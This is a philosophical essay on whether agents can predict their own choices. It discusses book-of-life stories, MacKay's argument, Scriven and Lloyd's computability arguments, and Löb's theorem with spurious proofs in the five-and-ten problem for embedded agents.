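Alvin Goldman's book of predictions, which Hunt cited, is a "book of life", a written record of a person's future that comes true even though the person reads it. Goldman (1968), in *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life*, also imagines a reader who tries to prove the book wrong. He looks up an action listed for a few minutes ahead and resolves not to perform it. Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) quotes the end of the story. The reader remembers the action as due at 3:19, sees that it is already 3:21, and thinks he has refuted the book. When he opens it to make sure, he sees the words "He is reading this sentence" in the entry for 3:21, and the clock still shows 3:21.

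For each moment that the reader looks up, the book needs only one self-consistent entry. Its author must account for everything that affects the reader's response, including his wish to refute the book and his poor memory for times. Entries he never looks up are easier to write, since they need to fit only the effects of what he has already read. The story shows that a counterpredictor must not only want to defy a forecast but also remember it correctly and have a chance to do something else. Futility Closet reads Goldman as arguing that a determined world with such a book in it is possible, not that we live in one.

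Goldman's reader is also a problem for MacKay, because the reader rejects the forecast and is mistaken. The forecast therefore meets one of MacKay's two tests for an unconditional claim. The story does not settle the other test, which is whether the reader would have been right to believe the forecast. If he had believed the entry from the start, he might not have opened the book again at 3:21.

### Velleman's epistemic freedom

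For a man who goes along with any forecast, two forecasts are self-consistent, one of porridge for breakfast and one of prunes. Velleman, who treats intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs, bases an account of freedom on a similar situation, in which the person makes the forecast himself. Suppose the man would have porridge if he believed he would have porridge, and prunes if he believed he would have prunes. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that the two beliefs contradict each other, but whichever he adopts will be true. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. The man's evidence does not require him to adopt one belief rather than the other.

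Joyce and Jenann Ismael have a related account, but *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that it concerns beliefs about decisions, not acts. If the kitchen had run out of porridge, the man's belief that he will eat porridge would be false, but his belief that he has decided on porridge could still be true.

Velleman's kind of freedom is compatible with determinism. The man's lifelong liking for porridge may determine which belief he adopts, and the scientist may know this, but the man would still have been right if he had adopted the other belief. This situation fits MacKay's fourth step best, because a man who rejects the forecast "porridge" and decides on prunes has made no mistake.

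But the same function c also describes a highly suggestible man, who does whatever anyone tells him he is going to do. If the scientist picks the forecast, she picks his breakfast, and it would be odd to call him especially free. Epistemic freedom explains why evidence does not settle his choice, but not what makes the choice his own. That depends on how he comes to believe one of the two forecasts rather than the other. On Velleman's account, he adopts the one he wants to come true, so his reasons for preferring porridge determine his choice, just as the price and the penalty determine the purchasing agent's decision about the contract.

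### Contrary choosers and probabilities

When MacKay gave *Man as a Mechanism* as a talk, Major C. W. Hume asked him about a man who would choose prunes "out of cussedness" if told he would choose porridge. A scientist could privately predict prunes and tell him "porridge". MacKay replied that she could not claim the man ought to believe what she told him, and that her real prediction would no longer be reliable if she offered it to him. If the man would also choose porridge when told "prunes", either forecast would be false if she gave it to him, even though she could know exactly how he would respond to each.

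Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011) makes a similar point about a contrary reader called Fred Schmidlap. No book of life that Fred reads can be correct, but a psychologist could still predict the color of his socks and keep the prediction secret. Less contrary people could read their own books without trouble. The textbook raises the question of whether this gives Fred free will. It seems not, since Oldenquist's punched-card machine would falsify forecasts just as well.

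The scientist might try to avoid the problem by announcing a probability. Let p be the probability of porridge that she announces, and let c(p) be the probability that the man will then choose porridge. The announcement is self-consistent when c(p) = p. If c is continuous, meaning the response never jumps as the forecast changes, at least one value of p satisfies this equation. The difference c(p) − p cannot be negative when p = 0 or positive when p = 1, and since it changes continuously, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1.

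Herbert Simon used reasoning of this kind in 1954 to show that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if the forecast affects how people vote. Suppose a candidate would get 64 percent of the vote if there were no forecast. If the pollster publishes a forecast of x percent, some voters switch to the underdog, and the candidate gets 72 − 0.2x percent. A published forecast of 64 percent would therefore be wrong, because the candidate would get only 59.2 percent. If the pollster publishes 60 percent instead, the candidate gets 60 percent and the forecast is correct.

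A self-consistent forecast can exist even if the corrections never end. Suppose c(p) = 1 − p. A scientist who starts at 0.2 will correct this to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and so on forever. But solving p = 1 − p gives a self-consistent forecast of 0.5.

A large electorate responds almost continuously because different voters change their minds at different points, but a single deterministic chooser may switch abruptly. Suppose the man has prunes whenever the announced probability of porridge is at least 0.5, and otherwise has porridge. Then c(p) is 1 for every p below 0.5 and 0 for every other p, so it never equals p. If the scientist announces 0.4, he is certain to have porridge, and if she announces 0.6, he is certain to have prunes.

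Announcing an intermediate probability cannot help with any deterministic chooser, because each announcement leads to one definite action. If the purchasing agent chose by a pseudo-random draw, someone who didn't know the seed might reasonably announce 0.5, but anyone who knew the seed and the program could work out exactly what the agent would do on hearing it.

### Is the chooser ever mistaken to reject a forecast?

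MacKay's fourth step depends on distinguishing a man who believes the forecast he hears from one who does not, and c(f) leaves this distinction out. A corrected forecast only has to be true if he believes it, but to have an unconditional claim on his assent, it must also be true if he disbelieves it.

Hasker objected that the scientist could calculate that the man would believe her. Disbelief would then be a mere logical possibility, like his turning into a toad when he heard the forecast, and she would not need to allow for it. MacKay answered that the test is whether the forecast would be just as accurate if the man disbelieved it, even if he can't or won't. Coghill thinks this reply fails by MacKay's own standard, because MacKay's definition of freedom requires that the person be able to falsify any forecast he learns of. A man whose brain state ensures that he will believe the forecast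 and fulfill it cannot falsify it.

A determinist can defend MacKay up to a point, because Pereboom's condition that a deliberator would do whatever she judged best also partly concerns circumstances that the past has ruled out. But Pereboom's condition is about what would happen if she judged the options differently, whereas MacKay's is about what would happen if the man took a different view of the forecast. It is much less clear why the man's freedom should depend on MacKay's condition.

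A more serious difficulty is that some people would act the same way whether or not they believed the forecast. Coghill never has beans with a full English breakfast. A scientist who examined his brain could tell him before a hotel breakfast that he will refuse them, and he would believe her and be right. Coghill uses the example only to show that a person can believe a correct forecast of his own choice. But he would presumably refuse the beans even if he disbelieved her, so he would also be wrong to reject the forecast, and it therefore passes both of MacKay's tests. Refusing beans is still a voluntary action, unlike a sneeze, because he would eat them if he came to think them worth eating. MacKay's conclusion therefore holds only for choices that could change with the person's attitude to the forecast, not for voluntary actions in general.

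### Is the onlooker's forecast still true?

MacKay drew a further conclusion about truth. He called the scientist's secret forecast "valid" for onlookers and indeterminate for the chooser, and reserved the word "true" for statements that everyone would be right to believe. MacKay (1965), in *The Recovery of Harmony*, compares the chooser to a character in a play. We can say that Hamlet decides to kill the king, but a Hamlet who believed this before he had made up his mind would not be the Hamlet we are describing. (Shakespeare also wrote about a man who hears a forecast and helps to fulfill it. The witches tell Macbeth that he will be king.)

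C. J. F. Williams objected that there are truths about a person that he alone cannot believe. If a man wrongly thinks it is Tuesday, everyone else can believe the true statement "he is mistaken in thinking it is Tuesday", but he cannot believe this of himself without contradiction. Norman reports MacKay's reply that the two cases differ, because the man who got the day wrong can later admit that he should have believed something else, while the chooser has made no mistake. That difference is real, but it concerns whether the man is at fault, not whether the statement about him is true.

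J. W. N. Watkins tried to make the forecast acceptable to everyone by adding conditions, such as that the man doesn't hear of it. MacKay replied that no number of conditions settles in advance what is true for the man, because the man settles that himself by making up his mind. But MacKay conceded that the man has no reason to deny that there is a secret forecast that distant observers are right to believe. The man would be deluding himself if he thought he could falsify it. This gives Williams and Watkins most of what they wanted. The man can know that the secret forecast is correct, even though he doesn't know which breakfast it predicts.

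Williams also argued that the obstacle is causal, not logical. Hearing the forecast makes it unreliable only because the scientist's data included the man's ignorance of it. If an astrologer could derive his choice from the stars, she could tell him without changing her evidence. This greatly limits what MacKay's argument can prove about self-knowledge. The plaintiff Gavin infers from what the other plaintiffs did that he will accept the offer, and his believing it does not change what they did. He should still consider whether expecting to accept might make him behave differently from them, but MacKay gives him no general reason to doubt the inference.

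### Coghill's objection about necessity

Coghill (2023), in *Behind the eye*, finds a different flaw, which logicians call the modal fallacy. Let A be the choice of porridge. Coghill distinguishes two claims:

- Necessarily, if the man is in state B, he will do A.
- If the man is in state B, then he will necessarily do A.

Given the laws of nature, determinism supports only the claim that the whole conditional, "if the man is in state B, he will have porridge", is necessary. Similarly, it is necessary that if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it does not follow that he could not have married. The choice of porridge is not necessary for either the scientist or the man, though Coghill thinks MacKay treats it as inevitable for the scientist and not for the man. Both can accept the conditional. The man can agree that he would have porridge if he were in state B, even though hearing this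 has taken him out of that state.

MacKay died long before Coghill published this objection, but his 1970 definition partly answers it. The definition requires only that a conclusion follow from theory and data that a person accepts, not that it be true in all possible circumstances. An eclipse is not necessary in that stronger sense either. MacKay can then state the contrast without the fallacy. The scientist can accept accurate data about the man's present brain state and draw the conclusion, but the man cannot accept the same data without making them out of date. The word "inevitable" makes MacKay's argument look worse than it needs to.

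Coghill tries to repair the argument by comparing two possible situations. If nobody tells the man about the forecast, he is in B and has porridge. If somebody tells him, he is not in B, so nothing follows from the conditional, and Coghill concludes that porridge and prunes are both possible. But the man must then be in some other state, B′, and in a deterministic world B′ also fixes what he will choose. The scientist cannot deduce his choice from B, which is out of date, but a colleague who read B′ and kept quiet could still predict it. Coghill's repair therefore does not show that the choice is metaphysically open.

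### Unpredictability and freedom

Even if MacKay were right that nobody can be told what they will choose, it would not follow that they are free. J. McDermott suggested in 1972 that MacKay's view amounts to "I'm free because I don't yet know what I'm going to do". MacKay denied that the chooser lacks any knowledge, because in his view there is no complete specification of the outcome that the chooser would be right to accept as inevitable.

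This reply fails wherever a self-consistent forecast exists, because the scientist could then tell the man something he would be right to believe. Until she does, he lacks knowledge that he could have. Fink concludes that the openness a chooser faces is epistemic after all. He accepts that a person might learn a true forecast of his own choice, and thinks the person would stop deliberating while consciously thinking of the forecast but could resume once his mind had moved on. Fink admits that this stream of consciousness may seem "a little schizophrenic". Hieronymi's example of the woman considering adoption suggests that the interruptions are unnecessary, since trusting her friend's prediction does not stop her from coming to see her reasons for adopting.

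MacKay's better reply is that he never defined freedom as unpredictability alone. According to Coghill, his definition also requires that the person be in a position to make the decision, and that the decision not be made unless he makes it. These conditions are plausible, but a person can meet them whether or not anyone can tell him what he will choose, as Coghill does when he refuses the beans.

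Hume also asked whether a computer program could be in the same situation as the man. MacKay answered that a program could reproduce the logic, but that a computer handles only symbols that stand for beliefs, so nothing is true or false *for the computer*. He thought that only persons have beliefs, not brains or machines. If the purchasing agent has beliefs, as it may on List's account, MacKay's argument applies to it as much as to the man at breakfast. If it has none, it can still be impossible to give it a forecast that it won't make false. A person and a machine without beliefs would then be unpredictable in the same way, and MacKay would need something else to explain why only the person is free.

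## Limits on predicting one's own computation

Oldenquist's punched-card machine is a simple counterpredictor. A program can do the same by reading a forecast of its own output, either 0 or 1, and printing the other number. The program has no beliefs, so MacKay's question of whether an agent would be right to believe the forecast doesn't apply. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that any machine able to compute a function with two possible values can run a program like this, even in a deterministic world.

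The counterpredictor is deterministic, since it always outputs 1 when given 0 and 0 when given 1. As with the contrary man at breakfast, an onlooker can predict it by seeing which forecast it receives and keeping her own forecast secret. An agent that forecasts its own choice seems worse off than the onlooker, because it cannot keep the forecast from itself.

### From Popper to Scriven

According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Karl Popper considered in 1950 a predictor that is part of the physical world it predicts. If it forecasts another system's behavior and that system learns the forecast, the system's later behavior depends partly on the predictor's, so the predictor must forecast itself as well. Popper argued that it cannot, partly for physical reasons and partly for a logical reason he took from Kurt Gödel, who had proved that any consistent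 formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided.

Popper inferred that even classical physics is indeterministic. He argued against "scientific" determinism, which adds to ordinary determinism the claim that someone inside the world could in principle calculate every event beforehand. His argument is a good reason to reject this added claim, but not determinism itself, which does not imply predictability.

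Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that prediction can fail even if the predictor tells nobody what he expects. He imagined a chooser who cares more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between her best and worst options. His proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The predictor has some information about the chooser and reasons correctly from it.
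2. The chooser knows what this information is, and has time to work out everything it implies about her choice before she chooses.
3. Suppose the information implies that she will turn her head left. She works this out and turns it right.
4. The information therefore implied something false, so some of it was false. If all of it is true, it cannot imply what she will choose.

The chooser could also make herself hard to predict by choosing at random, but with two options the predictor would still guess correctly half the time. If she instead repeats his reasoning and does the opposite of what he concludes, his prediction will be wrong. Scriven argues that even an onlooker who knows about both of them will fail to predict her if she wants to defy him and knows what he knows. But if one predictor expects her to turn left and another expects her to turn right, she cannot defy both.

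Scriven adds that a computer could take the chooser's place, since one can easily program it to defy forecasts and give it the predictor's information. He concludes only that determinism does not make everything predictable in principle, not that determinism is false.

### Can both sides finish calculating?

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument has a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations. Scriven gives the chooser enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the result is interesting only if the predictor also has enough time, since otherwise his failure just shows that he was too slow. These requirements may conflict, because the predictor has to take account of what the chooser calculates, while she has to repeat what he calculates. Suppose that each therefore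 needs at least one more step than the other uses. If the predictor uses p steps and the chooser uses a steps, then p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1, which is impossible.

If only the predictor finishes calculating, the chooser does not discover the forecast in time to defy it. If the predictor does not finish, he has no forecast and can only guess. So for any predictor there may be a chooser with enough time to escape him, and for any chooser there may be a predictor with enough time to predict her. Scriven needs the stronger claim that a single chooser could escape every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson add that giving her unlimited time would not help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and both would then calculate forever unless both could finish.

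This reply succeeds against Scriven because he needed to show that the two requirements can be compatible, and he did not. Lewis and Richardson did not have to prove that the requirements always conflict, and they do not prove it. But their reply does not help somebody who has to type a forecast into the counterpredictor, because that machine has no long calculation to finish. As Ismael notes, a predictor who must reveal the forecast will fail however much time and computing power he has, because the forecast comes before the output and helps to cause it.

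### Ismael on defying a forecast

Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, imagines someone who claims to know the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe, predicts one of your actions, and tells you the prediction. Most people would say you could make it your policy to do something else, and carry it out. But determinism seems to imply that such a predictor could exist and would be right. Your policy would then have to fail, perhaps because you always slipped or forgot.

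In her 2019 paper, Ismael answers that determinism does not imply that anybody inside the universe could know enough to make the prediction. In Newton's physics, a list of past events does not fix the next event unless the list is complete, because something missing from it could interfere. The same gap exists in special relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. Suppose somebody near you forecasts at noon what you will do at 12:05. A flash of light emitted at noon from five light-minutes away will reach you at 12:05, but the forecaster cannot know about it at noon. Ismael concludes that people can have the ability to defy any forecast they hear even if determinism is true, and that the openness of the future is not just a result of facts being hidden from them.

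Her point about missing information does little to show that the purchasing agent is unpredictable. The engineer can forecast the agent's verdict from its program, its saved state and the supplier's documents, all of which she has, without knowing the state of the universe. If she tells the agent her forecast, it may still be able to do something other than what she forecast, but the punched-card machine could do that too.

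Ismael's main point is more modest. Determinism seemed threatening because it seemed to make the ability to defy forecasts an illusion, and she shows that the ability is real. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. Syrakos may be right about prediction, but the objection is consistent with Ismael's claim.

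### The halting problem

A program can make a forecast wrong without reading it, if it can run the predictor's method and calculate the forecast itself. Takács reports that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the whole puzzle to this possibility and thinks it has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof about the *halting problem*.

Some programs stop and give an answer, while others run forever. For example, a program that compares offers until two comparisons in a row agree might never stop. The halting problem is to find one method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a year might stop a minute later or never. Turing proved that no method works in every case.

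In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies Turing's proof to what he calls deciders. A decider takes a decision problem and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, or never answers. Lloyd argues that no general method can compute what every decider will do with every problem.

The proof is short. Every program is a finite text, so we can give each one a number. Suppose that a program called Forecast takes the number of a decider and the number of a problem, always stops, and is always right. It prints 1 or 0 if that is what the decider will answer, and F if the decider will never answer. We can then use Forecast to write a decider called Contrary, which works as follows:

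1. Read a number k.
2. Run Forecast to find out what decider k does when it receives its own number, k, as the problem.
3. If Forecast prints 1, answer 0. If it prints 0 or F, answer 1.

Contrary is also a program, so it has a number, c. If we give Contrary the number c, it runs Forecast on itself, with three possible results:

| Forecast prints | What this means | What Contrary does |
|---|---|---|
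| 1 | Contrary will answer 1 | Answers 0 |
| 0 | Contrary will answer 0 | Answers 1 |
| F | Contrary will never answer | Answers 1 |

We assumed that Forecast is always right, but it is wrong in every row, so no such program can exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with the deciders down the side and the problems along the top, Contrary reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each decider is given its own number.

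In *Uncomputability and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) use a similar program to represent an agent who falsifies predictions about herself, and argue that free will must come from something beyond physics. The proof does not support this conclusion, because if Forecast existed, Contrary would be an ordinary deterministic program and would need nothing beyond physics to falsify Forecast's prediction.

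### Deciders with a deadline

Real choosers have limited time, so Lloyd also considers deciders that have at most T steps, where T can grow with the length of the decider's program and of the problem. If a decider has not answered by then, he counts its answer as "no". With this limit, a general method can forecast any decider's answer by running it for T steps. But Lloyd adapts a proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to argue that no general method can always give the answer within T steps.

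To see why, suppose we build Contrary from a forecaster for these deciders, and Contrary has 1,000 steps to respond to its own number. If the forecaster took 990 steps and reversing its answer took 5, Contrary would finish after 995 steps and make the forecast false. So a forecaster that is always right cannot be that fast. If the forecaster instead takes 1,200 steps, Contrary is still waiting for the forecast at step 1,000. Its silence counts as "no", and the forecaster can correctly report "no" 200 steps later. The forecaster could also finish just before the deadline, too late for Contrary to reverse the answer, but Lloyd's sketch of the proof ignores this case.

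The example also illustrates Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven. Contrary can prove the forecaster wrong only if it has enough time to use the forecast.

Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider that can simulate any program, including itself, and finds that it cannot always answer questions about its own decisions in the time it has to make them. He concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself, and that this explains why people feel free. On his view, people cannot in general know what they will decide without a process at least as demanding as deciding.

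### How far the results reach

This conclusion is stronger than the proofs support. They show that no single method correctly predicts every decider, but they do not show that any particular decider is unpredictable, even to itself. For any one yes-or-no decision, either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the correct forecast, although we may not know which.

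Lloyd thinks that a thermostat cannot predict what it will do because it is too simple to model itself, but this is only because it lacks the parts. We could add a circuit that reads a list of expected room temperatures and reports when the thermostat will turn on the furnace. If the thermostat is set to 19 degrees and the list gives 17 degrees for six in the morning, the circuit can correctly report that the furnace will be on at six. The thermostat can then predict its own behavior, and neither of Lloyd's results prevents this.

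The choices of more complicated agents can often be predicted without simulating their deliberation, too. Lloyd recalls that he and his wife went to the same restaurant for years, where he studied the menu for a long time and felt that anything was possible. He always ordered the chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would, because she remembered earlier lunches. Lloyd uses the story to show that a choice can be hidden from the chooser but not from others. But he could remember those lunches too, so he could have made the same prediction.

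The "Turing test" in Lloyd's title consists of four questions that a decider asks itself: whether it is a decider, whether it reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, whether it can at least partly simulate its own behavior and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last will probably believe that they have free will, while anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. The claim about lying is too strong, because a person may be able to predict most of her own lunch choices. The proofs show only that no method can predict every decider's decisions without ever failing, and Lloyd notes that better methods can fail less and less often.

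### Does the speed of a forecast matter?

*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) argues that Lloyd's time result is irrelevant to whether people are free. Krumm and Müller imagine John Smith, a cook who can make thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail, and a computer locked in a safe simulates what he will do. The simulation correctly shows him making the omelette, but it might finish before or after breakfast. If its success threatens John's freedom, it does so in both cases, so its speed cannot be what matters. Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts. They also argue that the difficulty of prediction may explain why people *seem* free, but not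 whether they are free.

They are right that speed does not matter to freedom, but it does matter to deliberation. If the forecast is available half an hour before breakfast, John can read it while he is still deciding, and he may then stop deliberating or make soup instead. A forecast that is ready only after breakfast cannot affect his choice. Lloyd's result is therefore relevant to whether a deliberator can know a choice in advance.

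Ismael instead objects that Lloyd's detour through computation is unnecessary, because even if you could quickly simulate your own decision, you could use the result to do something else. This explains well why a person who wants to defy forecasts cannot predict herself, but it does not apply to someone who would order chile rellenos whatever the simulation showed. Ismael's view is also closer to Lloyd's than her criticism suggests, since his proofs depend on Contrary, which uses a forecast of itself in the way she describes.

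### An AI agent with a step limit

Suppose the purchasing agent can write at most 20,000 tokens about each offer, and the company treats silence as a rejection. The agent always stops, so predicting its verdict doesn't require solving the halting problem. Lloyd's time result still applies to any forecaster that has to work for every possible program, but it gives no reason to think that this agent's verdicts on packaging contracts are hard to predict. If the agent can see from its record that it has rejected every contract with a penalty of more than half the price, it can predict that it will reject another such contract by comparing the penalty with the price, long before it finishes thinking about delivery dates and storage.

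However, the agent cannot fully simulate its deliberation step by step within that same deliberation. The simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on, so the agent would run out of tokens before reaching a decision. If it has no shortcut and nobody tells it the result, it can learn what it will choose only by choosing, so both options remain epistemically open to it until it decides. Ginet claimed that nobody can ever know their own decision before making it. The theorems support his claim only when an agent has no quicker way to work out its decision than making it, or would act against any prediction it made.

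## A program that reasons about its own source code

An agent that cannot simulate its whole deliberation may still be able to prove what it will do. We can often prove something about a program's output without running it. For example, a program that only adds even numbers will never print an odd one. An agent that knows its own source code might therefore prove which option it will choose before it has compared the options, and this can make it choose badly even when the choice is trivial.

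In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the problem to illustrate the difficulty of being an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the world it reasons about. A video game player is outside the game and can ask what each button would do. An embedded agent's choice is a fact about the world it is studying, and it will make only one choice. Demski and Garrabrant ask what it then means for one action to be better than the rest.

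### An agent that searches for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, each of which has access to the source code of both. The world program pays out whichever note the agent takes. The agent program works as follows:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take five, I get x dollars, and if I take ten, I get y dollars", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
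2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take five.
3. Otherwise, take ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes five. This is surprising, because one would expect the search to find no proof that five is better, and the agent would then take ten.

This is partly because of how "if" works in formal logic. A statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true (*vacuously* true) whenever A is false. If the agent is not going to take ten, then "if I take ten, I get nothing" and "if I take ten, I get a million dollars" are both true. But the agent acts only on statements it can prove, so we also need to explain how it could prove the first one before choosing.

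### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and can therefore express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable":

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

An article in *Inference* explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P" is true for every P. Yet the system can prove this statement only for those P that it can already prove. Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about a sentence that asserts its own provability. The system can prove that if this sentence is provable, then it is true, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable.

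Everyday trust works differently. A patient who is sure her doctor is always right can accept "if my doctor says I am well, I am well" without any reason to think she is well.

### How the agent proves that it should take five

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes ten, it gets nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
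2. The agent searches long enough to find the proof. Since P makes five look better than ten, the agent takes five.
3. The world program pays five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take ten, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 use only the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them too. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P".
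6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent therefore finds a proof of P, or of another statement that makes five look better, and takes five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, although it contains no logical error and its conclusion is true. The agent refuses the ten-dollar note because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, which is true only because the agent refuses. A longer search doesn't help, since it is even more certain to reach the proof.

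The agent resembles the suggestible man who does whatever anyone tells him he is going to do. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by Vladimir Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012), describes an agent that resembles him more closely. This agent gets its proofs from a separate program and acts on any valid proof that an action is best. The program looks only for a proof that the worse action is best and, by an argument like the one above, finds one. A program that offers only valid proofs can therefore still lead the agent to the worse option.

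### The length and order of the search

Step 2 assumes a long search, because an agent that stopped after a few lines would find no proof and take ten by default. Because the search is still limited, the argument also needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which logicians have proved.

The agent also treats the two notes differently, since it takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and the ten if it doesn't. An agent that treated them alike would look for a proof of what each note pays, then take the note with the higher proved payoff. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because a few lines of logic show what each note pays. But Slepnev points out that this might not work in a more complicated world. Suppose the world program has to finish a long calculation before it pays out the ten dollars. A proof of what the ten-dollar note really pays must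 then follow the calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it and so may be shorter. The purchasing agent would face this problem if it had to work through two years of deliveries to find out what accepting a contract would bring.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when an even-handed agent fails. His agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that tells it whether any given statement is provable. For each note, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the note would yield. Suppose it tries 5 first for the five-dollar note and 0 first for the ten-dollar note. If it were provable that the agent won't take ten, "ten yields 0" would be vacuously provable. The agent would then record 5 for five and 0 for ten, and take five. So if it is provable that the agent won't take ten, it won't. This implication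 is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable that the agent won't take ten.

The argument works only if the agent knows the order of its own search. Otherwise, it could not infer from the existence of a spurious proof that it would find that proof before an honest one. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous. He also proves that, in his model, the only search strategy that guarantees the best action is to start with the highest possible payoff for every action.

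### A Bayesian agent that is certain what it will do

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into a related problem. An ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. What a deterministic program does with a given input is a logical truth, so an ideal agent that knows its program and input has an act credence of 1 in the action it will take and 0 in every other. If it is going to take ten, then:

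P(gets $5 | takes five) = P(gets $5 and takes five) / P(takes five) = 0/0

This is undefined, so the agent has nothing to compare with the ten dollars. If it were going to take five instead, the value of taking ten would be undefined. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, which avoids dividing by zero but doesn't ensure that the agent's probabilities conditional on the action it won't take are sensible.

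Real agents don't know every logical truth and can't be sure that their hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty is enough to solve the problem. They imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left of two paths. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore expects the right-hand path to end badly and goes left, regardless of where the paths lead. Its probabilities for what would happen if it went right are well defined, but they describe what would happen to a broken agent.

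### Exploring at random

A designer can give the agent better evidence by making it take every action occasionally. With *epsilon-exploration*, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε. If it faces the same choice many times, it learns that the ten-dollar note pays more. If ε is 1 percent and the random choices are split evenly between the notes, the agent then takes the five-dollar note on average once in 200 rounds, which costs it 2.5 cents per round.

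The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might assume that what it learned from exploring doesn't apply to its ordinary choices. A deterministic agent that explores using a pseudo-random generator must therefore be unable to work out the generator's next output before it chooses. Demski and Garrabrant suggest getting the same effect by having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

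A more serious problem is that an action can have different results when an agent takes it at random than when it takes it routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may fail to foresee a random theft, or may excuse it as a one-off. The agent could then learn from exploring that stealing is profitable, although an agent that normally steals would never get the job. Exploration also suits small, repeated choices much better than large ones. The company would not want its purchasing agent to accept a ruinous contract to learn the result.

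### Doing whatever it proves it won't do

The other remedy is to stop the agent from foreseeing its choice. Vladimir Nesov devised a rule for this, which Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built into the following agent:

1. If the formal system proves that I won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. For each action, find a payoff that the system proves I would get by taking it.
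3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which is designed for agents that others can predict. Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent's formal system proved that the agent won't take five, the agent would take five, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only truths, so it cannot prove that the agent won't take five, or that it won't take ten, and the agent never has to act against such a proof.

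This also prevents spurious proofs. Suppose the system proved that the agent would get nothing by taking ten. It can also prove from the world program that the agent would get ten dollars by taking ten. Since the agent cannot get both, the system could prove that the agent won't take ten, which we have just seen it cannot do. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes ten.

Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle, which no computer can provide. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives a version that an ordinary program can run. Let L be the length of the longest honest proof that the agent needs. Before comparing its options, the agent searches for proofs about its own action that are up to slightly more than 2L long. If it finds one, it does the opposite of what was proved. A spurious proof no longer than L, combined with an honest one, would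 give a proof within this limit that the agent won't take some action. The agent would then take that action, so a sound system contains no such spurious proof. The agent has to avoid foreseeing its choice only until it has made it. But the designer must know L in advance, and a reader of Nesov's post pointed out, and Nesov accepted, that L may grow with the length of the check, because the check is part of the program that the proofs are about.

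Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about the rule because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its source code would keep the rule. The rule is also harder to use with probabilities. An agent that took any action to which it gave probability 0 might only raise that probability to something infinitely small, and the cosmic ray example shows that a tiny probability may not help much.

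*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that an agent could be misled without proving anything directly about its choice. Suppose the agent always pictures only the note it is about to take. It might prove that it will picture the five-dollar note, and also that if it takes ten it will picture the ten-dollar note. Together these imply any claim about the payoff from taking ten. But they also imply that it won't take ten, so an agent with an oracle would already have applied the rule. The objection is stronger against Nesov's version, which could miss that implication if its check were too short.

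### Do the options have to be open?

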